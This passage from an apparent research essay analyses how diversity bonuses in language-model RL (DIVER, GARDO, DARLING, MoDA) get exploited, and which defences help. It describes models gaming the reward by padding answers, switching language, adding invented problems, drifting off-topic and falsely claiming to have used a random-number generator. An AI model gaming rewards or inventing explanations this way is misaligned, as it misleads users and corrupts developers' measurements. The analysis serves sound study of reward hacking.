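They also present a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof can't hold for a bonus on finished responses. A model that always gives the same correct solution is optimal under the verifier alone, but with the bonus it earns less than a model that varies its correct solutions. If the bonus left the optimum unchanged, it would provide no lasting incentive for variety.

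DIVER produced less varied text than GRPO, with an average textual diversity of 0.70 compared with 0.81, and its formulas were less varied too. Yet it solved more of the mathematics problems within eight attempts, 60.8% compared with 57.4%. Much of GRPO's variety may have been in wrong answers, which DIVER was not designed to encourage.

*GARDO* (2025) uses a related defence in image generation. It multiplies an image's advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, but only when the advantage is positive. Being different therefore doesn't increase the advantage of an image with a below-average reward. The bar is the group's average reward, so in a group of poor images, the ones above that average still pass.

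### Semantic measures can be exploited too

A measure of meaning removes the easiest trick, which is rewording the same answer. A classifier trained to compare strategies should also ignore a switch of language or an added comment about difficulty, because neither changes how a problem was solved. This probably explains much of DARLING's advantage over the n-gram reward. But DQO's measure was also semantic, and it could still be exploited. An embedding of the whole text registers a real change of subject when the model adds a second problem, but doesn't account for whether the prompt asked for one.

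DARLING's own examples show a milder form of this. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the 70B model gave 53 all four times before training. After training it gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four responses included the claim that a cryptographically strong random-number generator had produced the number. A language model can't run one without tools, and a false explanation is worse than none. As with the two Bellroy recommendations, the explanation is an easy place to add variety when the answer is short.

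*Forty Shades of Blue* tests the combination of a semantic measure and a quality bar. Its method, MoDA, sets the bar somewhat above the worst of five responses from the original model. According to the abstract, this bar prevents language switching and long-windedness. However, the reward also contains separate penalties for wrong language, excessive length and faulty format. According to the results section, language mixing lowered quality in some cases when the language penalty was missing, so the bar alone was evidently not enough.

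Even with the penalties, the results depended on whether the model's written reasoning was turned on. The table gives NoveltyBench scores for Qwen3-8B in both settings. A distance of 1 means that two answers have no measured similarity.

| Version | Distance in meaning | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, before | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| with MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| Reasoning on, before | 0.258 | 4.90 |
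| with MoDA | 0.800 | 3.39 |

Both scores improved with reasoning off, but with reasoning on, the distance tripled and quality fell by almost a third. Relevant answers to the same question are usually somewhat similar because they share a subject, so an average distance of 0.80 suggests that some answers had drifted from the question. The scores alone can't confirm this, but they are what we would expect to see if the model were exploiting an embedding measure.

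### Outlier removal and random choice

The remaining defences act on the selection step. In the example with 60 passing responses and 3 bad ones, a developer could discard the three most novel responses and choose the next most novel. Under the two-standard-deviation assumption, this lowers the chance of choosing a bad response from 73% to 23%. DIVE's outlier filter is a more refined version of this step, and it also risks discarding rare good responses.

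Choosing at random from all 60 brings the rate down to 5%, as a quantilizer would, but gives rare good answers no advantage over common ones. A compromise is to choose at random from the ten most novel, which gives a bad result about 24% of the time in this example. Unlike outlier removal, this guarantees that with three false passes in the pool, the rate can't exceed 30%, however strange they are. Choosing from the 30 most novel lowers that limit to 10% but favors variety less.

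Neither defence does much to remove worthless differences once producing them has become a habit. If every response in the pool ends with an invented problem, none is an outlier, and a random choice will include the padding too. Random choice removes the incentive that creates the habit, but only if the developer uses it from the start.

### How much safety a bar provides

The evidence supports the claim that a quality bar limits the damage to faults the bar doesn't detect, but not the stronger claim that it makes the diversity criterion safe. That protection can still be valuable. In the MoDA experiments, a model trained on diversity alone, without the quality reward or the bar, had the highest diversity scores of all the versions tested, but its accuracy collapsed when it was given the numbered roles. Adding quality and diversity together without a bar worked only within a narrow range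 of diversity weights. A low weight gave little variety, and higher weights reduced accuracy.

But a quality bar also pushes the model towards the faults it misses. If wrong answers earn no bonus and new correct methods are hard to find, the easiest way to score well is to vary something the bar ignores. That includes nearly all of the text when the bar is a final-answer check, and anything the reward model fails to penalise when the bar is a reward model. A more sophisticated diversity measure changes which of these faults are rewarded, but it can't make the bar detect them.

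A developer can learn more from checking properties that the quality bar doesn't measure than from watching the quality and diversity scores in the reward. For mathematics, these properties include the amount of text after the final answer, the language of the response and the soundness of the steps. If a rise in diversity disappears when the developer cuts each response off at its final answer, the rise probably came from padding.
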